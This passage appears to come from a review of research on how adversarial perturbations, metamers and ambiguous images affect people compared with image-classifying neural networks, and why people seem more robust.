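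The design left open how the matches would be divided among the networks. To check this, Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose preferences came from each of the four networks in turn, adding enough random variation that they agreed with one another about as often as the real participants did. The network that supplied the preferences matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated choices on its own targeted images. By the same arithmetic, the other three must have averaged about 38%. A network with human-like boundaries would have stood out clearly, but none of the four did with the real participants.

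The simulation rules out any of the four networks sharing people's boundaries, but the 50% score does not measure how far the networks are from people. Four equally good but imperfect models would all score about 50% on such images, even if each made very few mistakes elsewhere, because the search collects only their mistakes. The score means that when two leading robust networks confidently disagree, people are about as likely to agree with one as with the other.

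Correspondence was a little higher when the analysis took confidence into account, comparing the strength of each network's preference with the participant's stated certainty. On a scale where 0 is no correspondence and 1 is close correspondence, the two convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15, both significantly above zero. The self-attention networks scored 0.02 and 0.07, neither significantly different from zero.

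### Networks that had no part in making the images

The results for the 17 further networks give a better estimate of the gap, because the search had targeted neither these networks nor the participants. Two people chose the same label 81.3% of the time, while a network and a person did so 67.3% of the time, a difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval 12 to 16). The best of the 17 networks agreed with people 73.2% of the time.

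Two of these networks agreed 67.2% of the time, no more often than a network agreed with a person, so the networks do not share a single non-human way of classifying the images. They may still share some errors. Suppose each image has a consensus label, and people and networks depart from it independently. To reproduce the agreement between people, each person must choose the consensus label about 90% of the time. Each network must then choose it about 72% of the time, and two networks would agree on only 60% of the images. The observed 67% is higher, which could mean that the networks share some errors, or that some images are clearer than others, since everybody tends to agree on clearer images.

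All of these figures are for images on which at least two robust networks disagree. These images are probably difficult for other robust networks too, so 67.3% would be far too low an estimate for ordinary photographs. It may be too low even for hybrid images in general.

Networks that scored higher on robustness tests did not agree significantly more with people. Reznik and colleagues correlated two measures of human agreement with each of the 17 networks' size, accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. The six correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With only 17 networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship. The results therefore do not support the idea that raising a robust network's benchmark score makes it more human-like. Because all 17 networks were adversarially trained,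 the experiment does not test whether robust networks are closer to people than standard ones are.

Reznik and colleagues attribute the mismatch to adversarial training, which does not directly constrain how networks classify pictures far from any training photograph, such as something between a lion and a truck. Different networks can therefore classify these pictures differently. People largely agreed about them, even though they had never seen such pictures either.

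Two features of the study limit how far this result qualifies the earlier successes in steering people. First, it tested different networks. Its four networks were trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 4 levels, while the best guide used by Gaziv and colleagues was trained with an ℓ2 limit of 3. Running that guide on the 1,008 images would connect the two studies and take little effort, because the images and the participants' answers are public. Second, more than half of the images set an animal against a vehicle, and participants could not answer "both" or "neither". Their agreement shows that they found the same class more prominent, but not that they saw a convincing example of it.

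### Ambiguous images that were not designed to divide

Searching for images on which people and networks disagree shows that such images exist but exaggerates how common they are. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) instead made ambiguous pictures without using the classifiers they planned to test. They started from the duck–rabbit, a nineteenth-century drawing that people can see as either animal.

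An image generator represents a text prompt as a list of numbers. The team mixed the lists for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in the proportion

(1 − α) × duck + α × rabbit,

so that α = 0 gives a duck and α = 1 a rabbit. They made 300 pictures with α between 0.3 and 0.7, varying how strictly the generator followed the prompt. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose one of the two animals. Eight standard ImageNet classifiers judged the same pictures. For both, the researchers estimated the boundary, which is the value of α at which "duck" and "rabbit" are equally likely answers.

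People's boundary lay between 47% and 49% rabbit, depending on the generator's settings. The classifiers' boundaries lay between 36% and 46%, so people usually labelled a picture that was 45% rabbit a duck, while most classifiers labelled it a rabbit. Seven of the eight classifiers labelled all 120 unmixed ducks and rabbits correctly, and the eighth made one mistake. The gap was smaller when the team repeated the experiment with elephants and rabbits. People's boundary lay between 48% and 53% rabbit, and the classifiers' between 44% and 53%.

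The exact midpoint is not a reliable reference point, because an equal mixture of two prompts may not produce an equally mixed picture. The difference between people and classifiers is more informative, though part of it may come from the labels. ImageNet has only two classes of duck, the drake and the red-breasted merganser, and a half-formed duck may resemble neither. Hu and colleagues did not test any adversarially trained networks. Their results suggest that ordinary classifiers place the boundary between two animals somewhat differently from people, by an amount that depends on the pair, and that when the difference is moderate, people and classifiers still agree on clear pictures.

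### Images that a network treats as equivalent

A standard adversarial image tests whether a network changes its answer when people would not. The converse test is to find very different images that the network treats as the same and check whether people do too. Vision scientists call physically different stimuli metamers if an observer cannot tell them apart, as when two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths appear exactly the same colour. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to networks.

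They took a photograph x and recorded the activity a(x) that it caused at one stage of a network. They then started with random noise and changed it, step by step, into an image x′ that would

minimize ‖a(x′) − a(x)‖ / ‖a(x)‖.

If the activity matches at one stage, it also matches at every later stage, because later stages receive no other input. The network therefore gives x′ the same label as the photograph. The researchers kept an image only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its activity matched the photograph's more closely than the activity matched within any of a million random pairs of ordinary images. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose one of 16 categories.

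People recognised most metamers from the early stages of a network, which still look like the photograph. Their accuracy fell at later stages and approached the chance level of about 6% at the last stage for all ten standard networks tested. Many metamers from late stages look like noise. Tramèr and colleagues call this kind of failure excessive invariance, but it occurs here on a much larger scale because there is no limit on how far the metamer's pixels can differ from the original's.

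Adversarial training made the metamers significantly more recognisable to people in every network Feather and colleagues tested, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. But metamers from the late stages of robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs, and some remained unrecognisable. As with fooling images, the forced-choice task may overstate how closely the networks match people.

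More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 standard and robust networks, robustness and metamer recognisability were strongly correlated (0.73), mainly because the adversarially trained group was better on both measures. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted attacks about equally well. The version that filtered out fine detail before reducing the image's resolution had much more recognisable metamers than the version that began with a stage modelled on the visual cortex. These results and those from controversial images suggest that adversarial training brings networks closer to people for some reason other than the degree of robustness it achieves.

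Most of the peculiarity is specific to individual networks. Metamers that people could not recognise were usually unrecognisable to other networks too, and other networks' performance predicted people's performance well. Reznik and colleagues found a similar pattern, with agreement near 50% when a network was the target and around 67% when it was not. A test that uses only images made from other networks can therefore miss a network's own worst failures. Whether individual people have comparable peculiarities is unknown.

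The search method may make standard networks look worse than they are. A network treats an enormous number of images as equivalent to a given photograph, and a search that starts from noise tends to find noisy ones. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search for images that differ as much as possible from a reference while a unit in the network responds in the same way. Other networks recognised the images produced this way from late stages of standard networks far more often than they recognised metamers, though people might do less well. Even if people did recognise them, the unrecognisable metamers would still show that standard networks do not share people's invariances.

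Kamao, Ono and colleagues' *MAME* (2026) measures human metamers more directly. A robust network supplies only the directions in which a photograph can change, and people's answers determine how far it can change before they notice. Participants saw the original and a changed version for 200 milliseconds each, then said which of them matched a third image. They were less sensitive to changes in statistics from the network's early stages than from its late stages. Kamao and colleagues infer that the network matches people less well in early processing, whereas Feather and colleagues found the largest discrepancies in late stages. The two results need not conflict, because Kamao and colleagues tested whether people notice a difference in appearance, while Feather and colleagues tested whether people can still name the object.

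### Pictures that people lose before the network does

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual constraint on an attack. The perturbation must be larger than a chosen ℓ2 size, and the network must still label the image correctly. Showing that people fail to recognise the object when the network succeeds requires human data, which Borji collected only in a pilot with five participants and 260 judgements.

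Participants saw small CIFAR-10 photographs and could choose one of the ten classes or "cannot tell". They named 85% of the unaltered pictures correctly, 63% of those with a perturbation of ℓ2 size 5, and 8% of those with a perturbation of size 16. At size 16, they chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The network was correct and almost fully confident throughout. On a 32 × 32 image, a perturbation of size 16 changes each color value by about 74 levels on the 0–255 scale if it is spread evenly, so it is not surprising that people could not recognize the object.

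Random noise of the same size reduced people's accuracy about as much, to 5% at the largest setting. The pilot therefore provides no evidence that these perturbations are especially destructive to human vision. It shows, on a very small sample, that a network can still assign a label with high confidence after people have stopped seeing any object. The paper's other estimates of human performance come from substitute networks and don't measure it directly.

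Adversarial training did not prevent this failure. An adversarially trained network that classified 45% of images correctly under a conventional attack still kept its label on all the heavily perturbed images designed against it. However, Borji's five participants saw only images made from a standard network, so it remains untested whether people could have recognised more in the robust network's images.

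## Why people are affected less than networks

Adversarial perturbations affect people less than networks in every experiment that allows the comparison, but the size of the gap varies widely. People need about twice as much perturbation as a robust network for the same disruption, and they are about a twentieth as sensitive as a standard network to changes of two levels per pixel value. The table compares the main experiments. For perturbed photographs, the last column describes a network that the researchers did not use to compute the perturbation.

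| Experiment | Images computed from | Budget | Viewing time | Answer options | Effect on people | Comparison with networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | ten standard networks | ℓ∞ 32 | 63–71 ms, then masks | two classes | errors 4–9 points above flipped perturbations | attack succeeds on 57–89% of images |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, untimed repeat | standard networks | ℓ∞ 32 | unlimited | two classes | errors 4.6 points above flipped perturbations | – |
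| Veerabadran and colleagues, Experiment 4 | six standard networks | ℓ∞ 2 | unlimited | two versions of one photograph | 2 points above chance | 35 points above chance |
| Gaziv and colleagues, standard guide | one standard network | ℓ2 30 | 200 ms | nine classes | little or none | severe disruption |
| Gaziv and colleagues, robust guide | one robust network | ℓ2 30 | 200 ms | nine classes | 90% leave the original class, 60% choose the target | same disruption at about half the budget |
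| Zhou and Firestone | one standard network | none | unlimited | 48 labels | 10% match the network, chance is 2% | – |
| Reznik and colleagues | pairs of robust networks | none | unlimited | two labels | two people agree on 81% of images | a network and a person agree on 67% |

### Which comparisons are fair

The cleanest comparison in the table is between the two rows for Gaziv and colleagues, where the photographs, viewing time, buttons and ℓ2 limit were the same and only the guide's training differed. The content of the perturbations must therefore explain why one guide's perturbations changed most answers and the other's changed almost none. The third row is also a fair comparison, because people and the held-out network answered the same question about the same pairs.

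Comparisons between other rows are less reliable. On a 256 × 256 image, the 2018 limit of 32 levels permits an ℓ2 norm of up to 56, yet those perturbations had far less effect than the robust guide's did at a norm of 30. Adversarial training is probably the main reason, but the 2018 experiment also used masks, offered only two classes and counted only the errors beyond those caused by a flipped perturbation. The first two rows are weak evidence that viewing time hardly matters, because the first group was staff at the researchers' institute in a darkened room and the second was online workers at their own screens.

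*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that such comparisons should separate what a system knows (competence) from what it does when tested (performance). Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Their clumsiness had hidden this knowledge until psychologists used a measure that needs no motor control. Paired comparisons can similarly reveal sensitivity to perturbations that a naming task misses. A person who correctly names every perturbed cat may still slightly favor the version that networks call a dog when asked which of two images looks more like a dog.

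A better test can also confirm that a difference is real. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language because its vocal tract might have been all that kept it from speaking, but it still failed to master the grammar. To compare people and machines, Firestone recommends placing human limits on machines, placing machine limits on people, and adapting the task to each. Experimenters have done all three with adversarial images. They have blurred a network's input as the eye would, made people choose from a list, and replaced the names of 120 dog breeds with "dog".

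A weakness of the principle is that a defender can attribute any remaining difference to a constraint that nobody has yet removed. A constraint is worth invoking only if we can use it to predict what would happen if it were removed. Inattention meets this condition, but even heavy inattention would explain little of the gap in Experiment 4.

### Shared features with different weights

Networks may rely heavily on faint patterns that people barely use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these patterns are real properties of photographs and help to classify them. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

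average of [ y × f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still points the right way after the worst permitted perturbation:

average of [ min over δ of y × f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small perturbation to the image can make it indicate the wrong one. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not the feature is robust.

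A simplified version of a case that Ilyas and colleagues analyse shows the consequences. Suppose a shape feature averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint texture averages +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. (These features keep their raw scale, and they vary independently.) The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, so shape gets a weight of 1 and texture gets 40. A typical dog scores

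1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5,

and any positive score means "dog". If an attacker shifts the texture from +0.1 to −0.1, the score becomes 1 − 4 = −3, and the classifier answers "cat". An observer who used only shape would not change their answer until the shape had moved by 1, five times as far. That observer would also classify only 84% of unaltered animals correctly, compared with 99% for the classifier that uses both features.

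To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each photograph in a training set until a standard network assigned it to another class, then gave it that class as its label. The resulting pictures all seem to have the wrong label. For example, a picture of a dog with an almost invisible perturbation toward "cat" was labeled as a cat. The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

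In one version of the experiment, the new class was chosen at random. The new network classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% expected from guessing. On the nine ImageNet categories that Gaziv and colleagues later used with people, it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after normal training. The perturbations could have added traces of visible features, which might account for a small part of this success.

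The other version removes that doubt. Each class had a fixed replacement label, so all dogs might be labeled "cat" and all cats "frog". Any visible features that leaked into training would therefore predict the wrong answer and lower the network's test scores. The scores fell to 43.7% and 64.4%, still far above chance. They are stronger evidence than the earlier, higher scores, which leaked features could have raised.

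The same features could explain transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original perturbations. On this account, people resemble a design that learns very little from the pictures, so perturbations from standard networks should influence them only weakly.

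The two-point bias is consistent with this explanation. When people name the animal in a single picture, its shape determines their answer. When they compare two versions of the same photograph, the shape is the same in both, so even a faint pattern can affect which one they choose. Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features incomprehensible to humans. People may be unable to describe these features, but the bias suggests that the features still have some influence on their choices.

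The bias does not show which kind of feature caused it. Veerabadran and colleagues required their perturbations to fool six networks and to still work after rotation, shrinking and shifting. Those requirements favour robust features, so people may have responded to traces of ordinary cat-like shape. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions whether non-robust features should be called useful at all, because Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks trained on labels, and a feature might help with that task without being informative more generally.

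Reznik and colleagues found that robust networks often don't place category boundaries where people do. This complicates the account, because the boundaries should match if people simply used the robust features and ignored the rest. Under the formal definition, a feature is robust if it survives pixel changes up to a set limit, and many features can do so without being the ones people use.

An experiment could test whether people respond to non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and that a new network cannot learn to classify from these perturbations. An experimenter could show people some pairs of photographs with Nakkiran's perturbations, and other pairs with perturbations computed from a network trained only on the fixed-replacement pictures. If people are weakly sensitive to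 non-robust features, they should favour the targeted version in the second set but not in the first.

Even a positive result would not explain why people give these features so little weight. The eye might lose them, later processing might suppress them, or people might never have learned to rely on them.

### What the eye discards

A network receives every pixel value exactly, whereas the eye samples an image densely at the centre of gaze and sparsely elsewhere. If this difference protects people, giving networks eye-like input should make them more robust, and people should become more sensitive as the perturbation becomes easier to see.

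*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Reddy, Pant and colleagues, 2020) tested the first prediction. One model sampled the image as the retina does, with the centre of gaze at each of five positions, and averaged the five results. In another, separate branches of the network processed crops of different sizes around each position, all reduced to the same resolution. This imitates neurons in the visual cortex that respond to large and small regions at the same point in the visual field.

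Both models withstood small attacks better than ordinary networks. At ℓ∞ limits of up to 0.02, or about five levels, accuracy under attack improved by 0 to 30 points, depending on the attack and the images. At larger limits, neither change made a significant difference. On CIFAR-10, every network without adversarial training fell to about 0% accuracy at a limit of 0.05, or 13 levels, and the adversarially trained network did better than both eye-like models. Reddy and colleagues let the gradient pass through the sampling step, so the improvement did not come from hiding information from the attacker. The retinal version kept its accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs, while the version with several crop sizes lost about five points.

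An eye-like input therefore helps, as expected, when the changes are so small that some of them get lost. It cannot explain why people keep naming the right animal at 16 or 32 levels, when the perturbation is often easy to see. Elsayed and colleagues gave their networks a retinal layer and still found perturbations that fooled all ten. Because they kept only the images that did this, their success rate doesn't measure how often the perturbations work, but even one such image shows that a strong signal can survive the blurring.

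Resolution also doesn't explain the difference between Gaziv and colleagues' two guides. Their pictures had 224 pixels across about 6 degrees of the visual field, or 37 pixels per degree. The finest pattern such a picture can contain alternates between light and dark pixels, at about 19 cycles per degree. According to Reddy and colleagues, the centre of the eye can resolve about 60 cycles per degree. So people could have seen even single-pixel detail near the centre of the picture if it had enough contrast. But people need more contrast to see fine patterns than coarse ones, and much of the standard guide's perturbation budget may have gone into faint, fine patterns.

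The second prediction could be tested more simply than it has been so far. An experimenter could filter a perturbation with a model of the eye's contrast sensitivity, strengthen what remains until participants reliably detect it, and then ask the usual question about which version looks more like a cat. If the eye is the main barrier, the human bias should rise toward the network's. The available results suggest that it would not rise very far. People detected more than 80% of perturbations at 8 levels in Redgrave and Czajka's bird images, but the average bias in Experiment 4 was only 5 to 7 points over budgets of 2 to 16 levels.

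### Feedback and longer processing

Signals in the standard networks run from input to output once. In the visual cortex, Elsayed and colleagues note, feedback connections outnumber forward ones many times over, and signals also pass between neurons at the same stage. Feedback from later stages could use the rest of the picture to correct a first impression, such as mistaking a spider for a snake. Because the 2018 perturbations seemed to stop working when people took their time, Elsayed and colleagues advised security researchers to explore these connections.

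If feedback corrects the errors, a perturbation should have less effect the longer people look. The 2018 spider image fits this prediction, since people often called it a snake when hurried but never when they could take their time. The later experiments fit it poorly, because perturbations still influenced people who could look for as long as they liked, and images made with the robust guide were about equally disruptive at short and long exposures.

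These results refute the claim that feedback removes all adversarial influence, but feedback may still remove patterns that conflict with the object's shape and leave those that fit a believable object. When a robust guide turns a frog into a convincing dog, later processing has nothing to correct. It could correct meaningless texture on a spider, and the 2018 perturbations contained more such texture.

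Evidence from networks also supports a possible role for feedback. Veerabadran and colleagues cite several studies in which networks became more robust when researchers added connections within a layer or in both directions between layers. But a mechanism that helps a network need not be the one that protects people. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) distinguish sufficient from necessary mechanisms in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. They found that a visual reasoning task might not need feedback, though earlier researchers had proposed that it did. Adversarial training makes networks more robust without feedback, so human robustness alone does not show that feedback is responsible.

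The existing studies differ in viewing time, but also in nearly everything else. A better experiment would show the same people perturbations from a standard and a robust guide, for durations from 17 milliseconds to several seconds, with and without masks. Participants would need to answer a question with no correct answer, such as which of two versions looks more like a cat, because accuracy improves with viewing time for reasons unrelated to perturbations. If the weaker claim is right, only the standard guide's influence should fade as viewing time increases.

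Neural recordings from monkeys could test the timing more directly. If feedback corrects the response in IT cortex, responses to the clean and perturbed pictures should differ most in the earliest spikes and less later on. A constant difference would suggest that the correction happens elsewhere or not at all.

### Richer training data and tasks

People learn to see from moving, three-dimensional scenes, and they use vision to walk, grasp and recognise faces as well as to name objects. A standard classifier learns from still photographs that somebody chose to take, and it only has to label them. A feature that separates cats from dogs in those photographs may be useless for anything else, so training on broader data and more tasks should reduce a network's reliance on such features.

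Some evidence suggests that networks are affected more than people partly because of how they are trained and how they represent images. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which networks resisted attacks better when researchers trained them on larger collections of images or on several tasks at once. They also cite improvements in networks that represent depth, separate objects from the background, or encode each object individually. Ilyas and colleagues altered training photographs so that only the features used by a robust network remained useful, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network was considerably more robust even though it wasn't trained on any attacks, so the training images alone can make a large difference.

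In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested whether current models trained on hundreds of millions of web images can handle distortions as well as people. Older tests used noise, blur and compression, which are now common in training data, so the team invented six distortions that are very rare online. One rebuilds the picture from small tiles that each contain another picture. Others cover it with stickers or geometric shapes, cut it into bent vertical lines, or alternate its brightness in a checkerboard.

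Nineteen students looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 classes, with a bonus for good performance. They gave 11,400 answers. The researchers tested 58 vision models on the full set and two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on part of it. The best model and the best person did about equally well on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, although people beat every model at the strongest vertical-line setting. The best model did far better than the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard.

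The comparison favours the models somewhat, because a group of 58 models has more chances to produce a high score than a group of 19 people. Still, people had a large lead in similar tests only a few years earlier. Exposure to distorted pictures explains part of the change. When Li and colleagues trained one model further on pictures with the new distortions, its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, and hardly fell on clean photographs.

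The models did not become more like people as they improved. Error consistency measures whether two observers make mistakes on the same images, from 0 (no more overlap than chance) to 1 (complete overlap). Between people and models it ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. Li and colleagues suspect that the models combine many cues, including the background, so ruining one no longer matters much.

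Resistance to distortions does not imply resistance to attacks, because an attack searches for the most damaging changes and a distortion does not. Zhao and colleagues' attack, limited to changes of 16 levels, succeeded on 60% of images against GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model than any in *LAION-C*. That figure has no direct human counterpart, because their viewers judged whether pictures looked perturbed, not what they showed. But participants in the 2023 experiments made relatively few errors in naming single pictures at the same limit.

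Networks trained against attacks resist them much better but lose some accuracy on clean images. Reznik and colleagues list results for their four robust networks at an ℓ∞ limit of 4 levels. The strongest correctly classified 79.7% of clean ImageNet photographs and 62.3% under a standard set of attacks, while the weakest managed 71.0% and 42.2%. Among their 17 other networks, larger ones tended to be harder to fool, though no closer to people.

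The training task may matter more than the amount of data. Reznik and colleagues cite work in which image generators, used as classifiers, relied on shape as people do, came close to human accuracy on unfamiliar images and made errors similar to people's. A generator must learn what a whole cat looks like, including everything a classifier can ignore. Nobody has yet shown that this aligns its category boundaries with people's on images designed to make models and people disagree.

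Training is the easiest of these explanations to test on people, because an experimenter can control what they learn. One group could learn unfamiliar categories, such as species of moth, from a few photographs, and another group from many varied ones, perhaps including video. Both groups would then compare pairs of photographs perturbed toward each species. If narrow training causes sensitivity to perturbations, the first group should choose the targeted version more often, even though both groups' eyes and brains work in the same way. Networks would need to be trained on the same two sets of images, so that the effect of narrow training could be compared between people and networks.

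### No white-box attack on people

People may seem robust only because attackers have never had a gradient to use against them, and so can't attack them properly. Security researchers have overestimated the robustness of networks for a similar reason. Several published defences appeared to work because they made the gradient useless to the attacker, but other kinds of attack showed that the networks were as vulnerable as before.

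Measuring how each pixel value affects a person's choices would take too long to be practical. Even if changing one value shifted those choices by two percentage points, which is far more than is likely, detecting the shift would take about 4,900 answers. A small colour photograph has 150,528 values, so at two seconds per answer the experiment would take about 47 years of continuous testing. Attackers therefore need a model to choose which changes to try, and the results depend on how good the model is, as the contrast between the standard and robust guides showed. Nothing suggests that today's best guide is the best possible, and for the same reason the monkey recordings give only a lower bound on sensitivity.

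Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give a theoretical reason to expect nearby errors in any imperfect classifier. Imagine a picture at distance d from a flat boundary, beyond which the classifier gives the wrong answer. Now add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The noisy picture crosses the boundary with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Rearranging gives

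d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is 0.23 away. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the noise typically has a norm of 5.54, more than 20 times that distance. A tiny change chosen by an attacker can therefore cause an error even when random noise rarely does.

Real boundaries are curved, but Ford and colleagues found that several networks followed this formula closely. In one ImageNet example, noise with a norm of 31.4 made a network misclassify a photograph as a miniature poodle only 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.25, and an attack found one at 0.19. Networks trained on noisy or adversarial images also made fewer errors in noise, and the adversarially trained network's nearest errors were further away than the formula predicts.

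Veerabadran and colleagues point out that the argument applies to human classifiers too, since people also make mistakes. But it is hard to apply to them. Gaziv and colleagues' noise with a norm of 30 corresponds to σ = 0.077. If that noise caused a wrong answer for 1% of the noisy copies of a picture, and the human boundary were flat, a change with a norm of 0.18 would be enough to cause an error. This is about a tenth of the change needed to turn a single pixel from black to white, and it is hard to believe that such a change could make anyone see another animal. With the robust guide, a perturbation needed a norm of 9 to push the target's share of human answers past 10%.

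The argument is probably flawed because people do not always give the same answer to the same picture. They blink, lose concentration or press the wrong button, and participants misclassified clean photographs almost as often as those with this noise. The argument requires a region of images that people misclassify, and errors of this kind do not define one. That region would have to contain only the images that a person gets wrong more than half the time, and very few pictures with moderate noise may be among them.

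The argument is stronger for pictures with heavy noise. A theorem about random noise implies that, for boundaries of any shape, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value and μ is the fraction of noisy pictures misclassified. With σ = 0.3, the noise has a norm of about 116, close to the distance between two different photographs. If people consistently misclassified 1% of such pictures, at least half of them would lie within 0.7 of a picture that people get wrong. Experimenters could estimate that percentage by showing people each noisy picture many times. The theorem does not show where the nearby errors are, and it does not imply that clean photographs have errors as close.

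Ford and colleagues also propose accuracy in noise as a check on defences, because measuring it requires no gradient. None of the failed defences they examined improved it. People pass this check easily, which is weak evidence that their robustness is real. A network that misclassified only 0.1% of the noisy copies of a photograph still had an error 0.19 away from the photograph. With noise of σ = 0.077, an error rate of one in a million would put a flat boundary only 0.37 away, and an experiment with a few thousand answers could not distinguish that rate from zero.

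Even if people must have some weaknesses, they need not share them with networks or with each other. According to Reznik and colleagues, Kriegeskorte (2015) suggested in *Deep Neural Networks* that each biological visual system may have its own weaknesses, which stay hidden because an attacker can hardly target one person. Averaging over many participants would also hide them. If a perturbation made one person in 50 see a dog and did not affect the others, the group result would look like a faint bias.

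Weaknesses particular to one person might resemble those of individual networks. Robust networks did much worse on controversial images when the search had targeted them than when it had targeted other networks. The only images that have targeted individual people are the handwritten digits that Wei and colleagues made for pairs of participants, and their effect may only have reflected different habits of answering. The 81% agreement between people in Reznik and colleagues' experiment is not evidence against personal weaknesses, because the search for the images in that experiment used only networks.

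The lack of a white-box attack on people cannot explain the whole gap between people and networks. The held-out network in Experiment 4 was not subject to a white-box attack either, and it still chose the targeted version on 85% of trials. The difference may arise because the perturbations came from networks much more like the held-out network than like a person. If so, people must differ from standard networks in the features that matter for these perturbations. It is not known whether people are less vulnerable overall or vulnerable to different perturbations.

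To test whether people seem robust only because past attacks were weak, researchers could borrow the daily cycle that Guo and colleagues used with monkeys. They would fit a separate model to each participant's choices, use it to compute perturbations within a strict pixel budget, and refit it overnight to the new answers. Each participant would also see the images made for the others, and the researchers would run the same procedure on some networks, giving the attacker access only to the networks' choices. If participants were swayed much more by their own images than by those made for others, and the effect kept growing from day to day, weak attacks would explain much of people's apparent robustness. If the procedure fooled the networks within days but barely affected people, weak attacks would be a much less likely explanation for the difference.
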